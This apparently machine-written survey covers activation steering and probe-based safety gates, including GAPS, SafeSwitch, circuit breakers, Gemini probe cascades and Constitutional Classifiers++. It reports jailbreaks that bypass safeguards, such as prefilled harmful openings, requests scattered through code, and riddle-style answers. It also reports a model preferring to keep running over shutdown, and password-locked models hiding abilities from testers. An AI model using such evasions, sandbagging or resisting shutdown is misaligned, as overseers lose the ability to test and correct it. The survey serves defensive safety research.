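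Suppose the first two dimensions average 3 on toxic text and 1 on acceptable text, with a standard deviation of 1. The third averages 1.1 on toxic text and 1.0 on acceptable text, and fails the fixed gate. The steering vector, acceptable minus toxic, is (−2, −2, −0.1). The current activation is (2.6, 1.4, 1.2), $g$ is 1 and $\alpha$ is 0.5. Ordinary steering would give (1.6, 0.4, 1.15), which pushes the second value below its average of 1 for acceptable text. GAPS gives (1.6, 1.4, 1.2), because only the first dimension both helps distinguish toxic from acceptable text and currently has a value typical of toxic text.

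The main test used 500 prompts that tend to elicit toxic text, with ten continuations of each. A second test measured how well each method stopped the models from mentioning each of seven concepts, such as football or babies. For each method, the researchers report the best result at any steering strength that met two limits. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, could rise by at most 5%, and the probability given to correct MMLU answers could fall by at most 3%. Concept mentions are reported as percentages of the rate without steering.

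| Method | Toxic text, Gemma-3 4B | Toxic text, Qwen-3 1.7B | Concept mentions, Gemma-3 4B | Concept mentions, Qwen-3 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 6.52% | 6.42% | 100% | 100% |
| CAST at each token | 3.70% | 3.56% | 64.7% | 66.8% |
| CAST with GAPS | 2.14% | 2.12% | 49.5% | 61.4% |
| DSAS | 3.52% | 4.06% | 68.0% | 66.4% |
| DSAS with GAPS | 0.48% | 2.32% | 53.1% | 59.2% |

The changing gate contributes most of the gain. With DSAS on Gemma, the fixed gate alone lowered toxicity to 2.06%, the changing gate alone to 1.26%, and both together to 0.48%. Fereidouni and colleagues chose the factor of seven on this model and task, so the 0.48% slightly favours their method. But the improvement doesn't depend on that choice, since factors from five to nine gave 0.40–0.70%.

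The changing gate treats unwanted and acceptable text as equally likely, which is far from true in most deployments. If 1% of text were toxic, the first number in the example would have to exceed about 4.3, not 2, for toxicity to be the better explanation. Fereidouni and colleagues suggest adjusting this assumption but did not test the change. They also learned the toxic curves from prompts the models read, so the gate may respond when a model quotes abuse in a moderation report. MMLU scores and perplexity on Wikipedia would probably not reveal such errors.

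A gate that uses only the current token can also mistake a brief fluctuation for a lasting change. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, propose a gate with memory that steers only a fixed share of tokens on average. It calculates how far the current activation falls short of a target, $e_t$, and keeps a running average of recent shortfalls, $\bar e_t$. The probability of steering is

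$$p_t = p_0 + \kappa_p e_t + \kappa_i \bar e_t$$

limited to the range from 0 to 1. With $p_0 = 0.1$ and both multipliers at 0.2, a shortfall of 1 after a long stretch on target might bring the running average to only 0.1 and the probability to 0.32. If the shortfall had lasted for many tokens, the average would be near 1 and the probability near 0.5. Eshraghi and colleagues report that this gate changed behaviour most, compared with other gates limited to the same number of steered tokens, when that number was small.

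### Guarded steering of shutdown responses

GAPS limits how much of an activation changes, but it doesn't check whether the change helped. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (Davaripour, September 2026) adds such a check. The model reads an invented scenario and chooses between STOP, which accepts a shutdown, and KEEP, which leaves the process running. The options are labeled A and B, and Davaripour presents each scenario with the options in both orders. No process is actually running, and the study measures only which label the model rates as more probable.

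A classifier first estimates whether the prompt concerns a shutdown. Its inputs are a summary of the activations at three layers and Jacobian lens scores for six words, including "survival" and "termination". If the estimate is below 0.45, or the model already prefers STOP, the procedure changes nothing. Otherwise it tries to steer at layer 10:

$$h' = h - a\,\lVert h\rVert\, v$$

The vector $v$ comes from gradients, which measure how a small change in each number of the activation would affect the model's preference for KEEP over STOP. The procedure tries $a$ = 0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20 in turn. The largest change is therefore a fifth of the activation's length, far less than Ferrando and colleagues added to control refusals.

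The procedure accepts the first step that lowers the probability of KEEP and makes STOP more likely than KEEP, provided the combined probability of these two valid answers stays at 0.5 or above and falls by no more than 0.02. Suppose KEEP starts at 0.50 and STOP at 0.46. A step of 0.05 changes them to 0.485 and 0.47, so KEEP is still more likely. A step of 0.10 gives 0.46 and 0.49, so the procedure accepts it and never tries 0.20. If the 0.10 step had given 0.30 and 0.32, the procedure would have rejected it, because most of the change would have come from probability moving away from both answers.

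Davaripour compared 160 versions of this policy on 240 training scenarios and tested the chosen one on 192 others. The classifier detected 72 of 96 shutdown scenarios and wrongly flagged 8 of 96 unrelated ones. With each answer order counted as a separate case, the model preferred KEEP in 84 of the correctly detected cases, and steering changed its preference in 2 of them. Both concerned the shutdown of Qwen itself, and none of the 51 cases about another process changed. In both successful cases, the model already chose STOP when the options came in the other order, so its preference for KEEP was probably weak.

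No answer to an unrelated question changed, even where the classifier raised a false alarm. This offers limited reassurance, because unrelated questions have no STOP option, and it is unclear how any change to them could have met the acceptance conditions. The study also has no comparison with a random vector given the same five attempts. The procedure requires information about which answer means STOP, and software with that information could select the answer directly, without steering the model.

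### How reliable is steering?

Conditional steering relies on the vector having the intended effect once the condition is detected. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested this with Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. On average, steering made the desired answer more likely, but it made that answer less likely for about a third of the questions. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across the sets.

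Other work suggests that the problem extends beyond this experiment. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) found frequent reversals, and suggested that some vectors work only because of accidental features of the prompt template. *Steering off Course* (Queiroz Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) found that the effectiveness of three other steering methods varied widely between models.

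Braun and colleagues' explanation is that a steering vector is usually an average of differences between pairs of activations, and that average may match few of the pairs. If one pair differs by (3, 0) and another by (−2, 0), the average is (0.5, 0), which points the wrong way for the second pair. Steering worked better on datasets where the differences pointed in similar directions and the two groups of activations overlapped less. Developers can measure both properties before they build a gate.

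Refusal seems easier to steer than many other behaviours. Adding the refusal vector to every prompt raised refusals of harmful prompts in all seven models that Lee and colleagues tested. But the largest Qwen model refused ten more of the 450 harmful prompts with CAST than with the vector on every prompt. CAST differs only in withholding the vector from some prompts, so either the vector had discouraged some refusals or the difference was chance. These results are little evidence about persuasion, which Chang and colleagues could not steer reliably.

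Steering is also sensitive to its settings. Useful thresholds for CAST were between 0 and 0.1 in Hermes 2 Pro, but between 0.4 and 0.6 for harmful prompts in Zephyr. The strength of the behaviour vector ranged from 1.1 in Zephyr to 26 in Danube, and Lee and colleagues had to find it by hand. GAPS calculates its two gates from each model's activations. It kept its advantage when Fereidouni and colleagues moved the intervention from layer 15 to layer 18, but they still had to search for the strength. Davaripour's procedure chooses the strength separately for each prompt, but the layer came from earlier exploratory work, without a systematic comparison of layers.

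Variation between prompts is harder to remove. CAST selects which prompts to steer, then steers them all the same way. GAPS adapts the change to the current activation but uses the same underlying vector each time. That vector may stop working in a new setting because steering vectors often transfer poorly when the prompt changes (Braun, 2025, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*). Rewording the training prompts doesn't solve the problem. Braun and colleagues tried seven formats, which often produced quite different vectors, but none worked clearly better than the others.

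Only Davaripour's procedure directly prevents reversed effects, because it discards any step that fails to produce the desired answer. It checks the model's output probabilities, which is a better test than running the activation probe again, since steering can lower a probe's score without improving the text. The drawback is that it left 82 of the 84 eligible answers unchanged. The check takes little compute only because there are two possible answers. For free text, a developer would have to generate steered and unsteered versions and have another model compare them, which would take more compute than having that model check the original answer.

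## SafeSwitch and circuit breakers: gates trained into the model

Developers can train a model's response to danger on many examples instead of adding a steering vector during a run. In *SafeSwitch*, Han, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a separate refusal component and used probes to decide when to switch it on. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) built on their earlier work in representation engineering to change the model itself, so that harmful answers break down without a detector.

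### SafeSwitch: two probes and a refusal head

Han and colleagues began by plotting activations from Llama-3.1-8B in two dimensions. In later layers, the line that best separated safe requests from harmful ones was almost at right angles to the line that separated refused requests from answered ones. They inferred that recognising a harmful request and deciding to refuse it are largely independent processes, which agrees with what Hauke and colleagues found for medical requests. The plot is weak evidence because it discards most of the 4,096 dimensions, but it suggested the design of the gate:

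1. The model reads the request. A request probe uses the activation of the last prompt token to estimate the probability that the request is harmful.
2. The model generates three tokens. A compliance probe then estimates the probability that the model is going along with the request.
3. The gate multiplies the two estimates:

$$p_{\text{unsafe}} = p_{\text{harmful request}} \times p_{\text{compliance}}$$

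4. If the product exceeds 0.5, the gate replaces the model's output head, the matrix that scores every possible next token, with a refusal head. Otherwise the original head stays in place.

Suppose a request for a phishing email scores 0.95 for harm. If the model starts to refuse, the compliance score might be 0.1, which gives a product of 0.095, and the gate does not intervene. If the model starts to write the email, the compliance score might be 0.9, which gives a product of 0.855, and the refusal head takes over. Two scores of 0.7 give only 0.49, so the gate does nothing even though both scores are fairly high.

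Hazardous concepts can be active whether a model refuses or complies, so the compliance probe is trained on labels that record what the model did with the request. Some of its success may come from the wording of the answer, since three tokens are often enough to recognise "I can't help". Han and colleagues measured F1, which combines the share of harmful answers caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Much of the information was present before the model had written anything, when probes on the last few layers of Llama-3.1-8B scored above 85%. With three tokens, F1 exceeded 90% in that model and 87% in the three others tested.

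To train the probes, the researchers took harmful prompts from SORRY-Bench and had GPT-4 write a harmless version of each with the same sentence structure. A question about which household cleaners could poison a neighbour's dog became one about which homemade desserts would suit a party. As with CAST's narrower conditions, the probes can't use sentence structure to tell the two kinds of prompt apart, but they can still use topic. Some of the false alarms listed in an earlier version of the paper, *Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior* (2025), seem to be reactions to topic. The request probe flagged "How do I kill a mosquito in my room?", a question about racial discrimination under Jim Crow, and a question about bombing a base in a video game. The gate also missed a harmful request that came after two harmless ones about quantum computers and programming.

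Han and colleagues trained the refusal head on detailed, explained refusals written by GPT-4. The head accounts for about 6% of the model's parameters, and they left the rest of the model unchanged. The probes add fewer than a million parameters. One 80-gigabyte graphics card can train and run the system. The refusal head uses the same final activation as the original head, so the model doesn't have to process the prompt again when it switches heads, but the second head takes up memory.

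### Fewer harmful answers, more refused questions

The table compares the original models, SafeSwitch, and a refusal head that is always on. The harmful requests come from SORRY-Bench and the harmless ones from XSTest, a set of safe questions that sound dangerous.

| Model | Harmful requests answered: original / SafeSwitch / always on | Harmless requests answered: original / SafeSwitch / always on |
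|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.1% / 6.6% / 2.3% | 73.5% / 62.5% / 36.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.6% / 11.1% / 2.8% | 70.5% / 61.5% / 40.5% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 71.8% / 9.0% / 2.0% | 74.0% / 54.0% / 30.0% |
| Ministral-8B | 80.9% / 7.6% / 0.8% | 79.0% / 55.5% / 2.0% |

On TrustLLM, another collection of harmful requests, the share answered fell from 19–37% to 8–13%. Han and colleagues report that harmful answers fell by about 80% overall. Simply adding a prompt that warned Llama the request was probably unsafe reduced harmful answers much less. With the warning, Llama still answered 49.4% of the SORRY-Bench requests, and it answered about as many XSTest questions as it did with SafeSwitch.

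The probes prevent many unnecessary refusals, most of all in Ministral, which refused almost everything with the refusal head always on. But SafeSwitch still refused 38–46% of the XSTest questions, 9 to 23.5 percentage points more than the original models. Han and colleagues describe the models' usefulness as largely intact because scores on trivia questions barely changed and scores on open-ended instructions fell by 1.6–5.5 points. Like the MMLU scores in *PatchBench*, those results are weak evidence of how the models handle borderline requests, such as a nurse's question about overdoses.

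The reduction in harmful answers would probably be smaller on unfamiliar requests. The researchers trained the probes on SORRY-Bench and the refusal head on both SORRY-Bench and TrustLLM. When they trained the refusal head on TrustLLM alone, Llama answered 29.6% of the SORRY-Bench requests instead of 6.6%. If the probes were unchanged, the extra harmful answers came from cases where the refusal head was on but failed to produce a refusal.

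### Circuit breakers: moving some activations and holding others

Ordinary safety training teaches a model to refuse, but the model can still produce a harmful answer if an attacker gets past the refusal. Zou and colleagues tried instead to disrupt the internal states that lead to the harmful answer. They hoped that all attacks, however phrased, would have to pass through similar states.

Their method, representation rerouting, uses two sets of examples. One contains harmful requests and answers. The other contains ordinary conversations and, for Llama 3, proper refusals of harmful requests. A frozen copy of the original model provides the activations for comparison. Training minimises

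$$\mathcal{L} = c_s\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(h_{\text{old}}(x_s),\, h_{\text{new}}(x_s))\big) + c_r\,\lVert h_{\text{old}}(x_r) - h_{\text{new}}(x_r)\rVert$$

where $x_s$ is a harmful example, $x_r$ is an example to preserve, and $h_{\text{old}}$ and $h_{\text{new}}$ are the activations of the original model and the one in training.

The rerouting term moves harmful activations away from their original direction. The cosine is 1 if the old and new activations point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. ReLU replaces negative cosines with 0, so going beyond a right angle doesn't reduce the loss further. If the original activation is (1, 2), a new activation of (2, 1) gives a cosine and loss of 0.8. At (2, −1), both are 0.

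The retain term keeps the other activations in place by penalising the distance they move. If the activation for an ordinary conversation moves from (3, 1) in the original model to (3, 1.5) in the new one, the penalty is 0.5. Without this term, training could satisfy the rerouting term by scrambling every activation.

The weights of the two terms change over the $T$ steps of training. At step $t$, the rerouting term has weight $c_s = \alpha(1 - t/2T)$ and the other term has weight $c_r = \alpha t/2T$, where $\alpha$ is a constant. Training therefore starts with the weight on rerouting and ends with it split equally between the two terms.

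Zou and colleagues applied the loss at layers 10 and 20 and trained only small additions to the weights. Training took 150 steps and 20 minutes on one graphics card, and the model needs no separate monitor while it runs. The loss pushes harmful activations away from their original form without specifying a replacement, so a model with circuit breakers may produce incoherent text instead of a clear refusal. The researchers used both perplexity and the usual refusal phrases to count refusals.

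### Robustness and over-refusal in later tests

In the original 2024 tests, circuit breakers reduced the average share of harmful requests answered from 38.1% to 3.8% in Llama-3-8B and from 76.7% to 9.8% in Mistral-7B. These averages cover ten test conditions, including direct requests and several kinds of jailbreak. One attack begins the model's reply with the opening of a harmful answer, so that the point where the model would usually refuse has already passed. Its success rate against Llama fell from 84.9% to 3.3%. General ability dropped by less than 1%. On 500 harmless requests from real conversations, the refusal rate rose from 2.2% to 6.2% in Llama and from 2.0% to 3.4% in Mistral.

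Later tests were less favourable. Within weeks, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) reported that a modified attack succeeded every time. The attack requires feeding the model arbitrary vectors in place of words, which ordinary chatbot users can't do, so the result is better evidence of what remains in the model than of the risk from those users.

Zou and colleagues had concentrated on single requests, but Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *X-Boundary*, retrained circuit breakers in three models to resist attacks that unfold over several turns. Attacks succeeded much less often, but the models refused between a fifth and just over half of the harmless prompts in four tests of over-refusal. They argue that some harmless questions, such as one about how methamphetamine harms the body, have activations close to those of harmful exchanges, so rerouting disrupts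 both. They added a third term to the loss to push the two groups apart, which reduced over-refusal considerably with about the same protection. They were promoting this alternative and had trained the circuit breakers themselves, so their exact figures may not apply to the original models.

These findings are consistent with the low refusal rates on real conversations in 2024, because most people never ask about anything near the boundary. Circuit breakers also seem to work best on harms similar to their training examples, as Zou and colleagues found when they trained on one category of harm and tested on others. In Rozenfeld and colleagues' 2026 comparison, which included scams and propaganda, circuit breakers blocked fewer than half of the harmful cases.

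### What an auditor can inspect

Zou and colleagues also compared their circuit breakers with explicit gates. They trained probes on the same data, used them to score every token of the answer, and replaced the answer with a refusal if any token scored above a threshold. They set the threshold so that both methods refused about the same share of harmless requests.

| Safeguard | Harmful requests answered, Llama-3-8B | Harmful requests answered, Mistral-7B |
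|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 32.6% | 80.6% |
| Linear probe | 9.0% | 19.0% |
| Small neural network as probe | 6.8% | 14.3% |
| Circuit breakers | 3.1% | 11.2% |

The explicit gates did nearly as well, but the test was easier for them because the attackers did not know about the probes or try to evade them.

An explicit gate offers somewhat weaker protection but gives an auditor much more to examine. SafeSwitch produces two scores for every request, so an auditor could run a hospital's or a newspaper's traffic through it and count the false alarms at each threshold. The scores also help locate errors. The mosquito question exposed a fault in the request probe. When another user asked for a toxic remark with letters replaced by symbols, the model refused, but the gate still raised an alarm. That error came from the compliance probe, so retraining the request probe would not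 have helped. An operator can also change the threshold without retraining anything.

The score doesn't show what the probe has learned to detect, and the score's quality depends partly on which activations the probe reads. Luo, Wei and Zhao, in *Detecting What Queries Seek*, argue that the residual stream mixes too much information for reliable intervention, so they use each layer's MLP output instead. Rozenfeld and colleagues had better results with attention outputs than with activations from inside the MLP, so the best location may depend on the task. An explicit gate doesn't require changing the weights. *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction in Language Models* reports that a simple linear classifier on one layer can enforce safety rules in several domains and languages.

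With a circuit breaker, an auditor normally sees only an answer, a refusal or incoherent text. The auditor can't tell from this whether a harmless question nearly triggered the circuit breaker, and has no threshold to adjust.

An auditor who has both versions of the model can learn more by comparing their activations. Zou and colleagues gave the original and modified versions of Llama 3 the opening of an answer about making methamphetamine. From layer 10 onwards, the activations of the two versions diverged sharply before either had generated a word of its own. The researchers suggest training a probe to recognise this change, so that an application can stop the answer and explain why. Adding this explicit detector would make the circuit breaker easier to inspect.

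### Gates that depend on who is asking

A security tester and a criminal can send the same request for attack code, and a probe that reads only the request would give both the same score. A gate needs information from outside the conversation to treat them differently. With SafeSwitch, an operator's software could verify the tester's account and apply a higher threshold to it. An operator using circuit breakers would need to run a separate version of the model without them for approved users.

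Another option is to train the condition into the model. *Efficient Switchable Safety Control in LLMs via Magic-Token-Guided Co-Training* describes one model with three behaviours: helpful within the law, unfiltered, and inclined to refuse. A special token in the system instruction selects the behaviour, and the unfiltered one is meant for developers testing the model internally. The token doesn't identify who is using it, so a stranger with a leaked token would have the same access as a developer.

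Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, used a similar condition to study whether safety tests can miss a dangerous ability. They trained models to imitate a strong model's answers when the prompt contained a password and a much weaker model's answers when it didn't. In the coding experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model learned to write code as badly as a 1-billion-parameter model unless it saw the password. Anthropic trained its sleeper agents in a similar way, but their trigger led to sabotage rather than competent answers.

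An evaluator who doesn't know the password could easily conclude that the model can't program. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore distinguish exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it performs well on representative examples of the task. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt makes it perform well, as long as the prompt doesn't supply the capability itself. For example, the prompt can ask the model to translate like a professional, but it can't include a French–English dictionary.

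The researchers then tried to recover the hidden abilities by fine-tuning the models without the password. For tasks with long answers, one good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the performance. A single solved problem can't teach a model to program, so this is strong evidence that the model already had the ability. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples. Training on one kind of problem also improved performance on others, even some with different passwords. Recovery was less reliable when the demonstrations were poor, which would be a serious limitation if a model's hidden ability exceeded its testers' ability.

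SafeSwitch suppresses a capability without removing it, since it keeps the original output head and anyone who controls the software can leave the refusal head off. It is harder to tell whether circuit breakers remove a capability or only suppress it. Zou and colleagues describe them as removing a model's ability to produce harmful output, but Schwinn's attack produced such output without changing the weights, so at least some of the ability must have remained. Fine-tuning can't always show which is true, because a model that needs many harmful examples before it gives harmful answers again may have learned the behaviour afresh from those examples.

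## Probes built for production: Gemini and Claude

A safeguard on a commercial service has to run on every conversation, so whether a company can use it depends largely on how much computation it needs and how often it raises false alarms. Unlike a circuit breaker, a probe has a threshold that an operator can adjust, and it adds little computation because it reuses activations the model already produces. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, reports that a linear probe reading every layer of Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

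### Probes for high-stakes conversations

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) measured how much accuracy a developer gives up for this saving. Its probes look for high-stakes conversations, in which the model's words or actions could have serious real-world consequences. These range from a request for help with money laundering to a patient's request for medical advice.

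GPT-4o generated the training data by producing high-stakes and low-stakes situations, then messages about them in different tones, lengths and languages. The researchers removed ambiguous examples and those that could be labelled from a few words alone. They trained probes on one middle layer of Llama-3.3-70B and tested them on six existing datasets, including medical notes, mental-health texts and deliberately harmful prompts. People wrote most of these texts, so they differed considerably from the training data.

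The average AUROC on the test collections was above 0.91. Fine-tuned and prompted language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters did about as well but needed roughly a million times as much computation. Prompted models with 27 and 70 billion parameters did better. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best language model caught 55%. Because dangerous conversations are rare, even a 1% false positive rate is too high for a gate. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither kind of monitor should act alone where a false alarm affects users.

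These results may overstate the accuracy of both kinds of monitor. GPT-4o labelled the test collections as well as the training data, and the researchers again discarded the cases it labelled ambiguous, which real traffic would contain. A developer who has some real traffic can improve a probe with a small number of labelled examples. Adding 32 from a test collection's own source helped, and with more, the probes outperformed the prompted 70-billion-parameter model. The fine-tuned language models might also have improved, but the researchers did not give them the extra examples.

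The probes had trouble detecting harmful requests inside otherwise harmless prompts. When a prompt asked for a three-day itinerary in Barcelona and then for instructions on harassing people in the street, the itinerary request lowered the score. Google DeepMind faced a much larger version of this problem with Gemini, which accepts inputs of about a million tokens.

### How a long input hides a short attack

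Kramár and colleagues trained probes on activations from a layer halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. The training data was about 3,200 short prompts and conversations, some of them attacks and others ordinary user requests. The tests included harmless questions that resemble attacks, such as how a famous data breach worked, and conversations that become malicious only after several turns.

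For the long tests, the researchers put a harmful request before, after or between large collections of program code. They made harmless long inputs similarly from ordinary coding requests, and these averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Training on inputs this long would have cost about 22 times as much, so they looked for a probe that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones.

The difficulty lies in pooling, which is how a probe combines the readings from many tokens into one score. Mean pooling takes the average:

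$$f_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the activation of token $j$ and $n$ is the number of tokens. An attention probe learns which tokens deserve more weight. It first passes each activation through a small neural network to get $y_j$, and then uses one learned vector, $q$, to set the token's weight and another, $v$, to score it:

$$f_{\text{attention}} = \frac{\sum_j e^{q \cdot y_j}\,(v \cdot y_j)}{\sum_j e^{q \cdot y_j}}$$

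Kramár and colleagues introduced MultiMax, which keeps only the highest score:

$$f_{\text{MultiMax}} = \max_j\,(v \cdot y_j)$$

In practice both kinds of probe have several sets of these vectors, called heads, and add up their results.

Suppose a probe averages the scores of a prompt's tokens and flags the prompt if the mean is above 0. In a ten-token prompt, four consecutive tokens contain a harmful request and score 4 each, and the other six score −1 each. The mean is (16 − 6)/10 = 1, so the probe flags the prompt. If the same four tokens appear in a 1,000-token prompt and the rest score −1 each, the mean is (16 − 996)/1,000 = −0.98, and the probe misses the request.

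An attention probe that gives each harmful token 20 times the weight of an ordinary one does better on the short prompt, scoring it 3.65. It scores the long prompt −0.63, because the 996 ordinary tokens together still outweigh the four harmful ones. MultiMax gives both prompts a score of 4.

| Pooling method | 10 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.00 | −0.98 |
| Attention | 3.65 | −0.63 |
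| MultiMax | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Attention within ten-token windows, then the maximum | 3.65 | 3.65 |

Taking the maximum, however, makes false alarms more likely as inputs get longer. If one ordinary token in 100,000 scores above the threshold by accident, a ten-token prompt will almost never cause a false alarm, but an input of 900,000 tokens almost always will. The method in the last row reduces this risk by sliding a ten-token window along the input, computing an attention-weighted average at each position and keeping the highest one. A single stray token with a score of 4 and a weight of 20 would then produce a score of 2.4, because its nine neighbours lower the average. Kramár and colleagues chose this windowed attention probe for their further experiments.

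### The probes' errors on Gemini

The researchers chose each probe's threshold on separate data to minimise a weighted error, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack. The last column gives this error on the test data.

| Classifier | False alarms, ordinary short prompts | False alarms, long inputs | Missed attacks, short prompts | Missed attacks, long inputs | Weighted error |
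|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pooling | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 6.18% |
| Attention | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax | 0.3% | 7.8% | 15.3% | 0.4% | 5.35% |
| Windowed attention | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 2.64% |
| Attention, trained on long inputs | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 2.04% |

The pattern matches the example. Mean pooling missed nearly every attack in a long input. MultiMax found almost all of the attacks but flagged 7.8% of harmless long inputs, and a 20-head version flagged 82%. The attention probe missed most attacks but raised no false alarms, although Kramár and colleagues say that attention probes raise too many on long inputs.

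They also say that one variant of the windowed probe outperformed every language model they tested, but its weighted error was 2.50%, worse than Flash's 2.04%. The ranking depends on how much a missed attack counts. When the researchers gave missed attacks a fifth of the weight and chose the thresholds again, the windowed probe in the table had an error of 0.88%, compared with 1.32% for Flash, but it then missed 16.7% of short attacks. The best probes probably come close to Flash, at less than a ten-thousandth of its cost.

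The design of the probe mattered far more than the random starting point of its training. Kramár and colleagues trained each design 100 times from different starting points and kept the version that did best on separate data. Choosing the best of the 100 reduced the error by a median of 0.3 percentage points, while switching from mean pooling to the best design reduced it by 3.9 points. They also used AlphaEvolve, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the best versions, to search through about 2,500 designs. It arrived at a form of MultiMax without being given one, and its final design had an error of 2.53%.

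None of their techniques significantly reduced the success rate of adaptive attacks, in which an attacker adjusts to the defence.

### A cascade with two thresholds

To reduce errors without paying for a language model on every prompt, Kramár and colleagues let the probe decide the clear cases and sent the others to Flash:

$$\text{decision} = \begin{cases} \text{allow} & \text{if } f \le \tau_1 \\ \text{ask the language model} & \text{if } \tau_1 < f < \tau_2 \\ \text{flag} & \text{if } f \ge \tau_2 \end{cases}$$

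With thresholds of −2 and 3, for example, the cascade would allow a prompt that scores −5 and flag one that scores 4. If a prompt scored 0.5, the cascade would send it to Flash and use Flash's classification.

The two thresholds needn't be equally far from the probe's usual cut-off. To find them, the researchers start by assuming that Flash judges every prompt, then reassign prompts to the probe from both ends of the score range. At each step, they choose the prompts that add the least error per Flash call saved. Reassigning prompts sometimes reduces the error, because the probe is right about some prompts that Flash gets wrong, so a cascade can be more accurate than either the probe or Flash alone.

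At its most accurate setting, the cascade had a lower error than Flash alone and sent Flash about 8% of prompts, although an appendix puts the share at about 3%. Kramár and colleagues report that a cascade can beat Flash at about 2% of Flash's cost. The 8% and 2% figures could both be right if they describe different settings, or if the prompts sent to Flash were shorter than average. The cost saving is much more certain than the gain in accuracy, because the error bars of most settings overlap.

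McKenzie and colleagues built a similar cascade but treated the conversations closest to the median probe score as the uncertain ones. They sent these to a language model and averaged its score with the probe's. A cascade that sent 40% of the conversations to a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model did as well as that model did alone on all of them. Selecting around the median suits their test data, where half the conversations are high-stakes and the median falls near the boundary between high and low stakes. In most real traffic the median conversation is plainly harmless, so a developer would need to select from a different part of the score range.

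### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's classifiers guard Claude against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They are called "constitutional" because their training examples come from a written set of rules about what the model may and may not discuss. An earlier version checked the user's input with one classifier and the model's output with another. Attackers got past it by scattering pieces of a request through harmless program code, or by having the model answer in riddles and code words that meant little without the question. Both methods also made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one such attack and to 49% under another.

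Cunningham and colleagues first replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the question. This exchange classifier was harder to fool but cost 50% more to run. They then put a cheaper classifier in front of it, and finally replaced the cheaper classifier with a linear probe. The finished system works as follows:

1. At every token, the probe joins the activations from all of the model's layers end to end and computes one score from them.
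2. It smooths the scores, so that one odd token can't trigger an alarm. During training, it averages them over 16 tokens. In use, it keeps a running average, which requires storing only one number.
3. If the smoothed score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a second classifier, which Anthropic made by fine-tuning Claude Haiku 4.5.
4. The system combines the two scores and refuses if the result is too high:

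$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

If the probe score is 2 and the classifier score is −3, the result is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25, so with a threshold of 0 the conversation would continue. In the Gemini cascade, by contrast, a high enough probe score alone flags a prompt.

Because the probe runs while Claude is writing, it has to judge unfinished answers, but each training label describes a whole exchange. An exchange may begin harmlessly and become dangerous near the end. If training punished every low score in an exchange labelled harmful, the probe would learn to distrust harmless openings. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight each position's share of the training loss by how harmful it already looks to the probe:

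$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}}}$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the smoothed score at token $t$. If three positions in a harmful exchange score −3, −2 and 4, the last receives 99.7% of the weight, and the probe can call the first two harmless almost without penalty. In a harmless exchange with the same scores, the last position again receives nearly all the weight, and training pushes its score down.

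The researchers tested the probe on attacks from human red-teamers, people who try to break a safeguard in order to improve it. About 1.4% of these attacks succeeded when the probe used the activations of all layers, and it performed worse with fewer layers. It did better than a small external classifier and nearly as well as the one based on Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The probe's scores agreed less with the Haiku classifier's scores than the small classifier's did. This probably explains why combining the Haiku classifier with the probe worked better than combining it with the small classifier, although the researchers chose the weights for each combination using the test data.

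| System | Computing cost, relative to the earlier version | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then the Haiku classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

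The final system uses about one-fortieth of the compute of the exchange classifier. In December 2025, Anthropic ran it on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without letting it affect users. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second classifier, and the system would have refused 0.05% of all traffic. Some of those refusals may have been correct.

Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% that Anthropic had published for the earlier version. Most of that improvement can't be due to the probe, because their own implementation of the earlier design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, and the two intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

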